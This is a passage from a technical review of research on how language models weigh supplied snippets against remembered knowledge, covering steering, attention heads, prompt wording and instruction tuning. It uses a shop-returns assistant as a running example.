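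N is the number of pairs, and each bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the snippet gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of 0. A model that is right 95% of the time under one instruction and 60% under the other has a pair accuracy of about 57% if its errors are independent.

Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples, and about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. It did much worse with the written instruction alone. Ten examples therefore worked nearly as well as fine-tuning when the test questions resembled the training questions.

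Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning. For example, the model is given a text in which London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, and must name the country Tunis is in. Accuracy fell sharply on these questions for models prompted with worked examples, but only mildly for fine-tuned models. Both methods did badly on arithmetic problems in which the text redefined a number, such as by setting 5 equal to 9.

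Minder and colleagues looked for where the model makes the choice by running both prompts of a pair and copying the output of some attention layers from one run into the other, at the last token only. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the snippet's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and later layers produce the matching answer.

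The researchers then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that held this choice. They trained it by swapping the stream's component along that direction between the two prompts, so that the swap would flip the answer. Once they had the direction, they could remove the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + c u

Here h is the stream at the last token, u is the direction (a vector of length 1), and c is the chosen value. Everything else in the stream stays the same. For Llama, c is 6 for the snippet and −6 for memory.

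Setting the direction by hand in the fine-tuned model gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction in the same comparison. In the instruction-tuned model, which had no training on the task, it gave 73%, well above what the written instruction achieved, even though the researchers had found the direction in the fine-tuned copy. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, scored 0% this way, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it did better than the fine-tuned model under the same conditions.

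So the instruction-tuned model could already answer from either source, but the written instruction did not reliably make it do so. Results across versions of Llama support this reading, since pair accuracy was higher when the two instructions moved the value further apart along this direction (a correlation of 0.908). The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. This evidence suggests that some unfaithful answers occur because the model doesn't select the snippet as its source, even though it can read the snippet.

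The implication for an evidence-only instruction is less clear, because failing either half of a pair lowers pair accuracy. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models obeyed an instruction to use only the document more reliably than one to use their own knowledge. If Llama 3.1 behaves similarly, it may make most of its errors when told to "ignore the context", and "only listen to the context" may work better than the pair accuracy suggests. The task also requires one-word answers, and both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text.

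### The same heads before and after instruction tuning

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) tested whether instruction tuning gives a model new attention heads for handling conflicts or changes how strongly the existing ones act. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models on 764 conflicts (870 for Gemma). Most were about which sport an athlete plays, and the rest about languages, company headquarters and capitals. Each false claim came either as one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or as a passage with invented support, such as a career in the NBA.

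The table gives the context-following rate in percent.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruction-tuned | Passage, base | Passage, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The instruction-tuned models followed the single sentence 41 to 50 percentage points less often than the base models. With the passage, the difference almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma but was 12 points in Qwen.

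Mostly the same attention heads mattered despite this large change in behaviour. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how much a small change in each one's output would move the model between the two answers. In each model family, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared eight to ten of their top ten heads. Only two or three heads per family switched between favouring memory and favouring the snippet.

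The connections between parts changed more. The researchers listed the 50 most important connections in each version, then divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The result was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. They conclude that instruction tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing heads, which they call gating, instead of building a new mechanism. This conclusion seems well supported for the heads but less certain for the connections, especially in Qwen.

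Another experiment tested whether these heads cause the behaviour. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their average values lowered the context-following rate in the base models by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. The drops in the instruction-tuned models were smaller (10, 12 and 34 points), partly because these models already followed the sentence less often. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The evidence for memory heads is weaker. Suppressing them raised the rate by 4 to 25 points, but in Llama the increase was no larger than with some random sets of heads.

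These results agree with those of Minder and colleagues, whose direction also worked across differently trained versions of the same model. Both studies suggest that further training mostly adjusts a mechanism the model already has, which may be why about 2,000 examples were enough to change how Llama chose its source. But Pandere and colleagues gave the models no instruction about which source to use, so their experiments can't show whether an evidence-only instruction acts through the same heads.

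### Why small models reject a sentence that large ones accept

The small instruction-tuned models followed a single false sentence 22 to 37% of the time, whereas the large models in Jeripity Venkata's study did so 85 to 99% of the time. Size is unlikely to explain this difference, because Fouilhé and colleagues found across 31 models that larger ones tended to rely more on memory, which would make them less likely to follow a false sentence.

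The format of the prompt is a better candidate. Pandere and colleagues gave the models raw text without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The single-sentence prompts contained no question, only text for the model to continue, such as "The official language of Afghanistan is French. The official language of Afghanistan is". This is an unusual way to use instruction-tuned models, which are tuned mainly on requests and replies.

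When Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording, Qwen3 14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time if a question followed the false sentence, but 71% of the time if an unfinished sentence followed it. The large models in Jeripity Venkata's study were asked a question, which may explain much of the gap.

The same problem affects the comparison between sentences and passages. The passages in *Rewired or Gated?* ended with a question and the start of an answer, but the single sentences did not. The passages also stated the false answer three to five times. Repetition can have a large effect without any added detail. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false sentence twice instead of once was enough to make every model in Pythia, a family of open research models, favor the snippet's answer in 85 to 97% of cases. Coherent writing may therefore explain less of the difference than the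 table suggests.

The choice of facts probably explains little. Many of Jeripity Venkata's questions were about obscure subjects, but Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence almost every time, so they must have followed it for most of the well-known subjects too.

Differences in training may matter more. Fouilhé and colleagues found that training after the base stage lowered the share of answers drawn from memory by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. Testing the small and large models with identical prompts would help separate these explanations, but neither study did so.

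Rejecting the claim that Messi plays basketball is sensible in most settings, but the same tendency could make a model reject a short snippet that is correct. Pandere and colleagues suggest supplying more elaborate evidence, so the shop might retrieve the whole section on returns instead of one sentence. The risk is probably smaller for the shop than for facts about famous athletes, because the model's "30 days" is only a guess based on what other shops do.

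### Unfaithful text in longer answers

In most of these experiments, the answers were no more than a few words long. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers by Llama 2 7B Chat from the RAGTruth collection, focusing on cases where the supplied text was accurate and relevant but the model still wrote something the text didn't support.

They calculated two scores for each token of the answer:

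- For each attention head, they took the 10% of tokens in the supplied text that the head attended to most, and measured how similar the model's internal representation of them was to that of the token in the answer. A high score suggests that the model is using the text.
- For each feed-forward layer, they measured how much the layer changed the probabilities of the next token. They treated a large change as a sign that the layer had added remembered information.

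Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average scores in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. The heads most closely linked to faithfulness were often ones that copy information between tokens. In unfaithful answers, the model more often lost the information after these heads had attended to the right text than went wrong because they attended to the wrong text. The later feed-forward layers also changed the probabilities more in unfaithful answers. Disrupting the copying heads or amplifying these feed-forward layers affected the probability of faithful answers more than doing the same to other parts of the model.

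In this account, the model finds the relevant words in the snippet, but remembered information outweighs them before the model writes its answer. The shop assistant might attend to "14 days" in Snippet A and still write "30". A simple check of which words the model attended to would not reveal this error.

The two scores together can help detect unfaithful answers. Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP paper reports an AUC between 0.75 and 0.82 on RAGTruth for the better of its two detectors in each of three Llama models. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfaithful answer a higher score than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 2 7B, the detector only slightly outperformed the best existing method (0.75 against 0.73) and still ranked about a quarter of such pairs wrongly, so the two scores can't fully explain why answers are unfaithful.

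The role of feed-forward layers is the less certain part of this account. The score counts any change these layers make to the probabilities as remembered information, but they also process what attention has brought from the prompt. *More Than Memory* (2026) argues for this wider role and that the same layer can help or harm retrieval, depending on the kind the task requires. Jin and colleagues found that switching off the late feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL had little or no effect on its answers about capitals. The studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be correct, but it is premature to treat late feed-forward layers as the general source of unfaithful text.

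### Heads that change roles

An attention head's role can depend on the prompt, so labels such as "memory head" and "context head" may not hold from one prompt to another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) picked the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the snippet's answer when the snippet was one false sentence. When the false claim came in a coherent passage, removing one of these heads lowered that probability by 17 points, and removing another lowered it by 13.

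The stable head roles in *Rewired or Gated?* are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding. *Rewired or Gated?* compared the same prompts before and after training, while Li and colleagues compared different prompts in one model. A head may behave much the same after instruction tuning and still respond differently to a sentence and a passage.

Removing more attention heads did not always help. When Li and colleagues tried to restore the remembered answer against a coherent passage, the answer's probability rose from 3% to 12% with one head removed and to 24% with three, but fell back to 14% with ten. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so changes that work separately can cancel each other out. Their method instead uses only heads that help across several kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second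 run.

A head's role may also vary within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the heads that copy from long texts as a fixed set, when the relevant heads may change from one token to the next. If so, the heads that account for the word "14" might not account for the rest of the sentence.

A model can also copy more from its snippets without becoming more faithful to the evidence. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered three small instruction-tuned models toward copying or toward memory. Steering toward memory had to be ten times as strong, and worked only when applied to the tokens of the false answer. In the tests of steering toward copying, the supplied text mentioned a wrong answer without answering the question, in sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry." With the best setting,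 Gemma 2 2B copied the irrelevant word in 34% of cases on PopQA. A shop assistant with the same tendency might apply "21 days" from the phone page to the kettle, so a remedy has to improve which snippet the model uses as well as how often it uses one.

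## What the instruction to answer only from the snippets does

An instruction to answer only from the snippets changes how probable each answer is, but it removes nothing from the model's weights. A model told to use only Snippet A can therefore still produce "30 days", an answer it learned in training.

One way to describe the effect on the kettle question is as a change in the odds of "14" against "30". If q is the question, z the snippets and s the instruction, then

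P(14 | q, s, z) / P(30 | q, s, z) = k × P(14 | q, z) / P(30 | q, z)

where k is the factor by which the instruction raises the odds. Suppose k is 10, and those are the only two answers the model gives. If it would have answered "14" 70% of the time without the instruction, it now does so about 96% of the time. If it strongly expected 30 days and would have answered "14" only 10% of the time, the same instruction gets it to about 53%. A model that already answers "14" 99% of the time has almost nothing to gain. These numbers are invented, and k surely varies between questions, but they show why the same line can look decisive in one test and useless in another.

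### Six wordings of one prompt

The shop could phrase its prompt in several ways, and each tries to change something different.

| Wording | Prompt for the shop assistant | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Use the snippets below to answer the customer." | Points the model to the snippets without ruling out memory |
| Strict | "Answer only from the snippets below. Do not use anything else you know about returns." | Rules out memory |
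| Attributed | "According to the snippets below, how long does the customer have to return a kettle?" | Turns a question about returns in general into one about this text |
| Speaker | "The manager said: 'You may return goods within 14 days of delivery.' In the manager's opinion, how long does the customer have?" | Asks what somebody said, which general knowledge can't answer |
| Quote first | "Copy the sentence that answers the question, then answer it." | Puts the snippet's words just before the answer, where they may influence it more |
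| Loose | "Consider the snippets, but use your own judgement about what is reasonable." | Lets the model weigh the snippets against memory |

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a similarly loose prompt, the opposite of an evidence-only instruction. It tells the model to prefer "the more reliable information" when the retrieved text conflicts with well-established knowledge. This might suit a science tutor whose documents contain errors, but it would suit the shop badly because the model could choose a 30-day returns period, which sounds more reasonable than the shop's real one.

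Quoting first seems to make little difference. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), it raised the share of citations that matched the supplied facts by 2.8 percentage points and lowered the score for correct answers by 2.1 points.

### Strict, standard and loose prompts in ClashEval

*How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024; later renamed *ClashEval*) compared three of these wordings on GPT-4 Turbo, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and cities from Wikipedia. The model first answered each question without a document, which gave its remembered answer. The average probability of that answer's tokens served as a measure of the model's confidence.

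The researchers then supplied the relevant document, edited by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with plausible or absurd ones (Miami became Fort Lauderdale or "Miameme"). One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The original document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4 had answered 20 mg without it. With the document, GPT-4 gave the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg. Answering 20 mg when the document gives 300 mg is unfaithful to the document, but safer.

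With the standard prompt, the model followed the document less often when it gave its remembered answer a higher probability. The slope of this relationship averaged −0.23 across the six subjects, so the model followed the document about 18 percentage points less often when that probability was 90% than when it was 10%. The difference was about 8 points for news and 36 for dates.

The strict prompt, which told GPT-4 not to rely on previous knowledge, produced a higher context-following rate than the loose prompt at every level of confidence. The rate also fell more steeply with the loose prompt as confidence rose. Wu and colleagues plot the gain from strict wording but give no number for it, so the result is better evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters. They add that strong memories could still override the document under the strict prompt.

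### Bob's opinion and counterfactual examples

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for prompts that would keep a model faithful to the supplied text better than a direct instruction does. The main model was text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues applied the name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory.

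Their speaker prompt put the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also tried adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt. Some tests used ordinary examples, and others used counterfactual ones, which paired an edited passage with the answer it supported. The table gives the context-following rate in percent.

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
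|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 59.0 | 43.3 | 86.9 |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 71.9 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| Separate instruction | 74.2 | 54.6 | 86.2 |
| Bob's opinion | 79.4 | 60.6 | 90.1 |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 79.1 | 64.7 | 90.9 |

The instruction lowered the memorisation ratio, which measures how often the model answers from memory instead of from the passage, by 15 points. Software had written the instruction, and it was quite mild, with one version telling the model only to read the information and answer the question. Presenting the passage as a statement by someone named Bob and asking for Bob's opinion lowered the ratio by 20 points. Counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts known facts, lowered it more than any wording did. Once they were in the prompt, the best wording lowered it by only another 4 points. The ratio fell from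 35.2% with the plainest prompt to 3.0% with the best combination.

Adding ordinary examples to the prompt made the model less faithful, probably because the passages in those examples agreed with what it had learned in training. A model can answer such examples correctly without using the passage. Prompts with sample questions should therefore include some that the model cannot answer without the passage.

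The wording mattered less on a second task, in which the model had to name the relationship between two people or things mentioned in a text. The best wording raised the context-following rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 15.3% to only 21.6%, while counterfactual examples with no special wording raised it to 76.3%. This small model may have been better at following examples than a description of what to do.

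These changes did little harm when the passage was unedited. Text-davinci-003 included the correct answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt and 90.5% with Bob and the instruction together.

The edited passages could be internally inconsistent, a weakness that Xie and colleagues later criticised. One of them replaced Lady Gaga with a singer called Bosco as the star of a Super Bowl halftime show, but it still mentioned "her most recent studio album Joanne", which is Lady Gaga's. The model answered "Lady Gaga" until the prompt asked for Bob's opinion. Some of the model's apparent reliance on memory may be a reasonable reading of an inconsistent text. The models are also old, and asking for Bob's opinion can improve results much less when a model already follows the document almost every time.

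### The instruction in newer models

In Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence tests, all five models followed the document when told to use nothing else, but four of them nearly always did so without the instruction. Canedo's tests show the instruction's effect more clearly because some of them included facts that didn't help answer the question.

Canedo gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 125 questions, each with about 50 short facts from Wikidata, a public database. The strict prompt was to answer "using only the provided facts" and list the facts used, and the permissive prompt was to use the facts along with their own knowledge. Canedo scored the answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct one.

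| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts from another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When the prompt contained facts from another question, the permissive wording let the models answer from memory. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Under the strict prompt, they mostly declined to answer, even on questions they could answer unaided. The same happened when the prompt contained no facts. A second strict wording had a slightly stronger effect.

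The strict prompt's slightly lower score in the top row is not good evidence that the restriction hurts performance when the facts are right. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program treated differently from free-form answers. When Canedo changed how the program read free-form answers, the strict prompt scored higher. The restriction's effect when retrieval works is therefore still unknown. The comparison in the bottom row is also imperfect, because the unrestricted models there received a third prompt, which told them to answer as well as they could.

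Comparing models under different prompts can also lead to false conclusions about retrieval. Canedo first compared models that had the facts and the strict prompt with models that had neither. On questions that needed four steps of reasoning, the facts seemed to lower the score by 0.338. When both groups had the strict prompt, the facts raised the score by 0.147, although that gain was not statistically significant with only 12 questions. Canedo withdrew the original finding. A fair test of either the snippets or the instruction has to hold the other constant.

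*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model followed the instruction just as strictly with ordinary text. Given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it answered correctly from memory 83.7% of the time, about six percentage points more often than with the passages that retrieval normally supplied. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Part of the six-point gap may come from the different prompt, since a prompt without passages can't sensibly tell the model to use only the context.

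The instruction looks very effective in these results, but most of the tests required only a short answer and gave the model an obvious way to decline. Researchers who use the instruction don't always rely on it alone. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers told a model to answer only from retrieved documents so that it could imitate experts in different subjects. They also removed questions that the model could answer without them, because earlier work had found that models often add remembered information despite such instructions.

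A related test shows that a short addition to the prompt can greatly change one behaviour and harm another. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents that search the web over many steps. They chose questions on which each model was confident of a wrong answer. They then added a short clause to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task, telling the model to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflict, and still give a final answer. The clause doesn't specify which source the model should follow, so it isn't an evidence-only instruction.

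On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, the instruction to answer only from the snippets raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that acknowledged a specific uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Accuracy also fell, from 50.2% to 37.3%, on comparison questions where GPT-5 wasn't already confident in a wrong answer. The researchers didn't test whether these drops were statistically significant, and the results varied between agents and tasks. One Qwen model became more accurate on GAIA, another set of tasks, though on only 13 questions. Anyone who adds such an instruction should check accuracy as well as the behaviour it is meant to improve.

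### Why the instruction sometimes fails

The snippets often lack information needed for a good answer, and the model fills the gap from memory. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, the retrieved biography of Shakespeare mentions only *Hamlet*, and the model answers correctly from memory. There is no conflict to reveal the problem, and the reader can't check the answer against the source.

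The best evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from a test using programming textbooks. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) tested six older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, on 90 popular Stack Overflow questions. Each prompt contained up to ten passages from a textbook and required a page reference for every statement. Even so, the median share of an answer's clauses that matched the textbook ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5.

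The models' examples often included material that wasn't in the textbook. When asked how to read a file with a particular encoding in the language Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a tool called UTF8TextConverter, which the textbook never mentions.

The percentages are not very reliable. Software counted a clause as matching if its numerical representation was similar enough to that of some clause in the book, and the results depended heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. A faithful paraphrase or a reasonable inference could fail to match. The prompt also required references but did not explicitly forbid outside knowledge, so it was weaker than an instruction to answer only from the snippets.

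A second experiment better supports the gap-filling explanation. Sovrano and Bacchelli kept the answering prompt the same but also retrieved passages for up to five related questions, such as what a dependency is when the original question was "What is dependency injection?" The matching share rose from 33% to 55% in Llama 3 8B and by about a third on average, though the gain for GPT-4o was not statistically significant. If the shop's assistant keeps adding claims about return postage, retrieving the postage page may therefore help more than repeating the instruction in capital letters.

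Strong memory is the second cause with good support. ClashEval found it in GPT-4, and the instruction didn't fully prevent it in newer models either. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when passages implausibly contradicted its memory. But how well known a fact is doesn't fully explain how hard it is to change a model's answer. Augenstein reports that answers were harder to change for facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is surprising, because one might expect the answer to be easier to change when a model has seen several versions of a fact.

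The evidence on long or noisy prompts is mixed. In Canedo's tests, replacing all the surrounding facts with unrelated ones left the score for correct answers almost unchanged (+0.003), as long as the facts needed for the answer stayed in the prompt. The share of citations that matched the supplied facts fell slightly, from 91.4 to 88.8%. Prompts with up to 200 facts did no measurable harm. With whole documents, the effect depended on the model. When Wu and colleagues supplied five documents instead of one, accuracy with correct information fell from 93.9 to 84.3% for Claude Opus but only from 94.1 to 92.2% for GPT-4o. Noise can cause errors, but these results don't show that it makes models stop following the instruction, because the model may have used the wrong document.

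There is little evidence for another common explanation, that models can't tell what they have read from what they remember. Models abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, and most of Jeripity Venkata's models switched sources when told to, which they could hardly have done if they generally couldn't tell the two apart. Minder and colleagues also found an internal direction that encodes which source to use. Models may still lose track of the source partway through a long answer, but none of these experiments tested that.

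The other explanation is that training models to be helpful makes them stray from the evidence. The textbook study comes closest to supporting this, because its prompt asked for a detailed answer with examples where needed, and the models often went outside the textbook for those examples. But the researchers didn't test the prompt without that request, so the result can't show whether the models have a general habit of helpfulness or were following a second instruction. A shop that tells its assistant to be "as complete as possible" and also to use only the snippets may itself be causing the problem.

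### When the instruction is enough, or unnecessary

If the passage is clear and the model is capable, a stricter instruction may improve little on the standard prompt. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 unedited documents, its answers matched the reference 94% of the time, compared with 34.7% without documents. It gave its remembered answer in about a fifth of the failures, or roughly 1% of all questions. A stricter instruction could at most have prevented those failures. The later version of the study found a similar result in six models, which gave a wrong remembered answer despite having a correct document only 2 to 4% of the time.

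The kettle question is an easy case of this kind because Snippet A is short and explicit, and the model's "30 days" is only a guess. A current model would probably answer "14 days" with or without the strict wording. The instruction is likely to matter more when Snippet A is missing from the prompt. A model that follows it will then decline to answer instead of guessing, although getting a model to decline when it should is a separate problem.

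Telling a model to answer only from the snippets does more harm when the model's memory is good. In the textbook study, retrieval missed the only mention of a Pharo operator called "yourself", and the smaller models wrongly told the user that it didn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by relying on memory, which made them less faithful but more useful. The instruction does less harm in the shop example, unless the retriever finds last year's returns page first, in which case an assistant that follows the instruction perfectly will give every customer the wrong date.

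## How general instruction tuning affects reliance on supplied text

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning at first makes models more faithful to the text in their prompts, as one would expect from training them to follow instructions. Later in the same training, the models went back to relying more on their memory, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

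### An early rise and a later fall

Goyal and colleagues trained three open models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) using three public collections of requests and responses (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they measured how often the model followed a text that contradicted its memory. They wrote new conflict tests for this, because name-swapping software often misses some mentions of the original answer:

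- Biographies of 500 real people with the names exchanged, so that Enrico Fermi paints the *Mona Lisa*.
- 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat.

They also used an existing test that asks the model to end a famous saying with the wrong word, for example to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

As Llama 2 7B trained on TULU, its context-following rate on the conflict tests rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to decline. The final rate on the conflict tests is still slightly above the starting rate, so by this measure tuning did not make the model less faithful, although most of the early gain was lost.

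The peak often came before the model had trained on all the data once, which is too early for ordinary overfitting. The decline that followed was not apparent from the benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, science reasoning and reading comprehension. Only the reading comprehension benchmark, SQuAD, has questions about a passage, and because its passages are unedited, a model can often answer correctly from memory.

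Even when the test prompts included the line "Answer the question based on the input context only," the model's reliance on the supplied text fell by a similar amount as training went on.

### Examples that don't require the text

The model shifted towards memory even on facts that its training data had not covered. Goyal and colleagues removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or its capital, about 5% of the total, and tested the model on capitals. Its reliance on the text still rose and then fell. This suggests that the shift was not simply due to the model learning new facts in training that contradicted the test passages.

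The fall in reliance doesn't seem to come from having too few training examples with supplied text. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include such text, but training on those alone produced the same rise and fall. So did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

A different filter discarded the 25% of training examples whose answers the model could best predict with the supplied text removed. After training on the rest of Alpaca, the model's reliance on the text barely dropped, and with SQuAD it did not drop at all. If the model already knows the answer, an example that includes a passage can still teach it nothing about using that passage.

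In their example, a text says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no knowledge of Emmy from training, so it needs the text to answer. If the text and question are about Einstein instead, the model can answer from the text or from memory.

Suppose training consists of these two examples. The loss for each is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and training raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. The losses in this table are made up.

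| Stage | Emmy: loss | Einstein: loss | Total loss | Emmy: push | Einstein: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| After early training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At the start, the model does badly on the Emmy example, so that example dominates training and makes the model rely more on the text. This slightly increases the loss on the Einstein example, because the model's memory supported "violin" more strongly than the text does. Einstein now has the larger loss, and the easiest way to reduce it is to rely on memory again. The loss on Emmy rises a little, but the total loss still falls. If a test passage then claims that Einstein played the flute, the model is more likely to answer "violin" than it was halfway through training.

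Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a very small network with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three parts, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and it scores the possible answers by

z = a_c v_c + a_s v_s + a_r v_r

where c is the supplied text (Bangkok), s the subject (Thailand) and r the relation (capital). Each a is the attention that part receives, and each v is the support it gives to the various answers. What the network remembers about Thailand is in v_s. If training changes only the attention, the first step moves it towards the text and the next step moves it back towards the subject.

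Two further results make the problem look harder to avoid. Adding a question that has no accompanying text, and that the network can already answer, increases the push towards the subject. If training can also change the v terms, the network starts to memorise the answers to examples like Emmy's and can then answer them without the text.

The proof is fairly weak evidence about real models, weaker than the filtering experiments. It covers only the first two training steps, holds for a suitably chosen learning rate (the size of each step), and assumes that at least half the examples require the text. In a full-sized Llama model, attention to the supplied text did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

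### Remedies that helped on some tasks

Many collections are hard to filter because they don't separate the supplied text from the request. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding counterfactual documents to the training data, using the name-swapped Natural Questions passages of Longpre and colleagues. On these examples, the model can't lower its loss by recalling the answer, because the answer it remembers is wrong.

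When the added examples numbered about 10% of Alpaca's own, the model became clearly more faithful on the altered biographies, which closely resemble those examples. It did no better at ending famous sayings with the wrong word. With TULU, where the additions came to only 1%, the model improved little even on the biographies. However, adding the examples to Alpaca lowered the model's accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%, perhaps because they had taught it to avoid answers that agreed with its memory.

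The failure on sayings matters little for a shop assistant, whose job is to answer questions from documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) rests on the same assumption and adds counterfactual examples to the training of a retrieval system, partly because of Goyal and colleagues' finding. The fall on SQuAD is more worrying, because most retrieved documents are true and agree with what the model remembers.

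The other remedy was to train only the weights that determine where attention goes and leave unchanged those more likely to store facts. This improved results on the invented events but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower the model's benchmark scores.

### What the chat template changes

Instruction tuning also teaches a model the format of a conversation. Every training example uses a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that these markers can themselves make a model worse at using the supplied text.

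Researchers hid one sentence in a long irrelevant document, asked a model about it, and counted how many of the sentence's key words appeared in the answer. They ran this test 400 times on each of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. With the chat template, six of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than their untuned versions. All eight did at least slightly better without the template.

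Seven of the eight tuned models scored less than 5 percentage points lower with the template than without it. The eighth scored 99.3% without the template, 84.7% with it, and 72.0% when the prompt also no longer supplied the opening words of the answer. Since the same weights did well without the template, tuning had not destroyed the ability to find the sentence.

With the template, the models attended less to the user's message, which contained the document, and more to the start of their own reply. Forcing attention back to the user's message raised recall in Llama 2 13B from 92.1% to 93.8%, about half the gain from removing the template. So the shift in attention seems to explain part of the lower recall, but probably not all of it.

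Wang and colleagues attribute instruction-tuned models' tendency to neglect supplied text to training data in which good replies rarely depend on what the user supplied. They called an example context-dependent if more than 60% of the attention from the reply's words went to the user's messages, as measured in the most relevant attention head of a small tuned model. By this standard, 10% of the examples in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM were context-dependent. The measure is rough because it counts attention to the question as well as to any document that comes with it.

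Their remedy is to add a special marker to the context-dependent requests during training. The model learns to attend more to the user's text when the marker is present, and a user can then add it to any prompt that includes a document. The researchers tested this on three base models and three training collections:

- On the hidden-sentence test, Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT improved from 33.8% to 70.1%, the largest gain.
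- On SQuAD, accuracy rose in all nine combinations, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points.
- On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates general helpfulness out of 10, scores rose in six combinations and fell in three. The worst fall was from 6.5 to 5.7, in the same Llama 2 7B model that gained most on the hidden sentence.

The paper concludes that the method does not compromise general instruction-following, which seems a little too strong given that last result. The sentence hidden in a hidden-sentence test also doesn't contradict anything the model remembers, so the test shows whether a model can find the text but not whether it would use the text over a remembered answer.

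### The same models trained with and without passages

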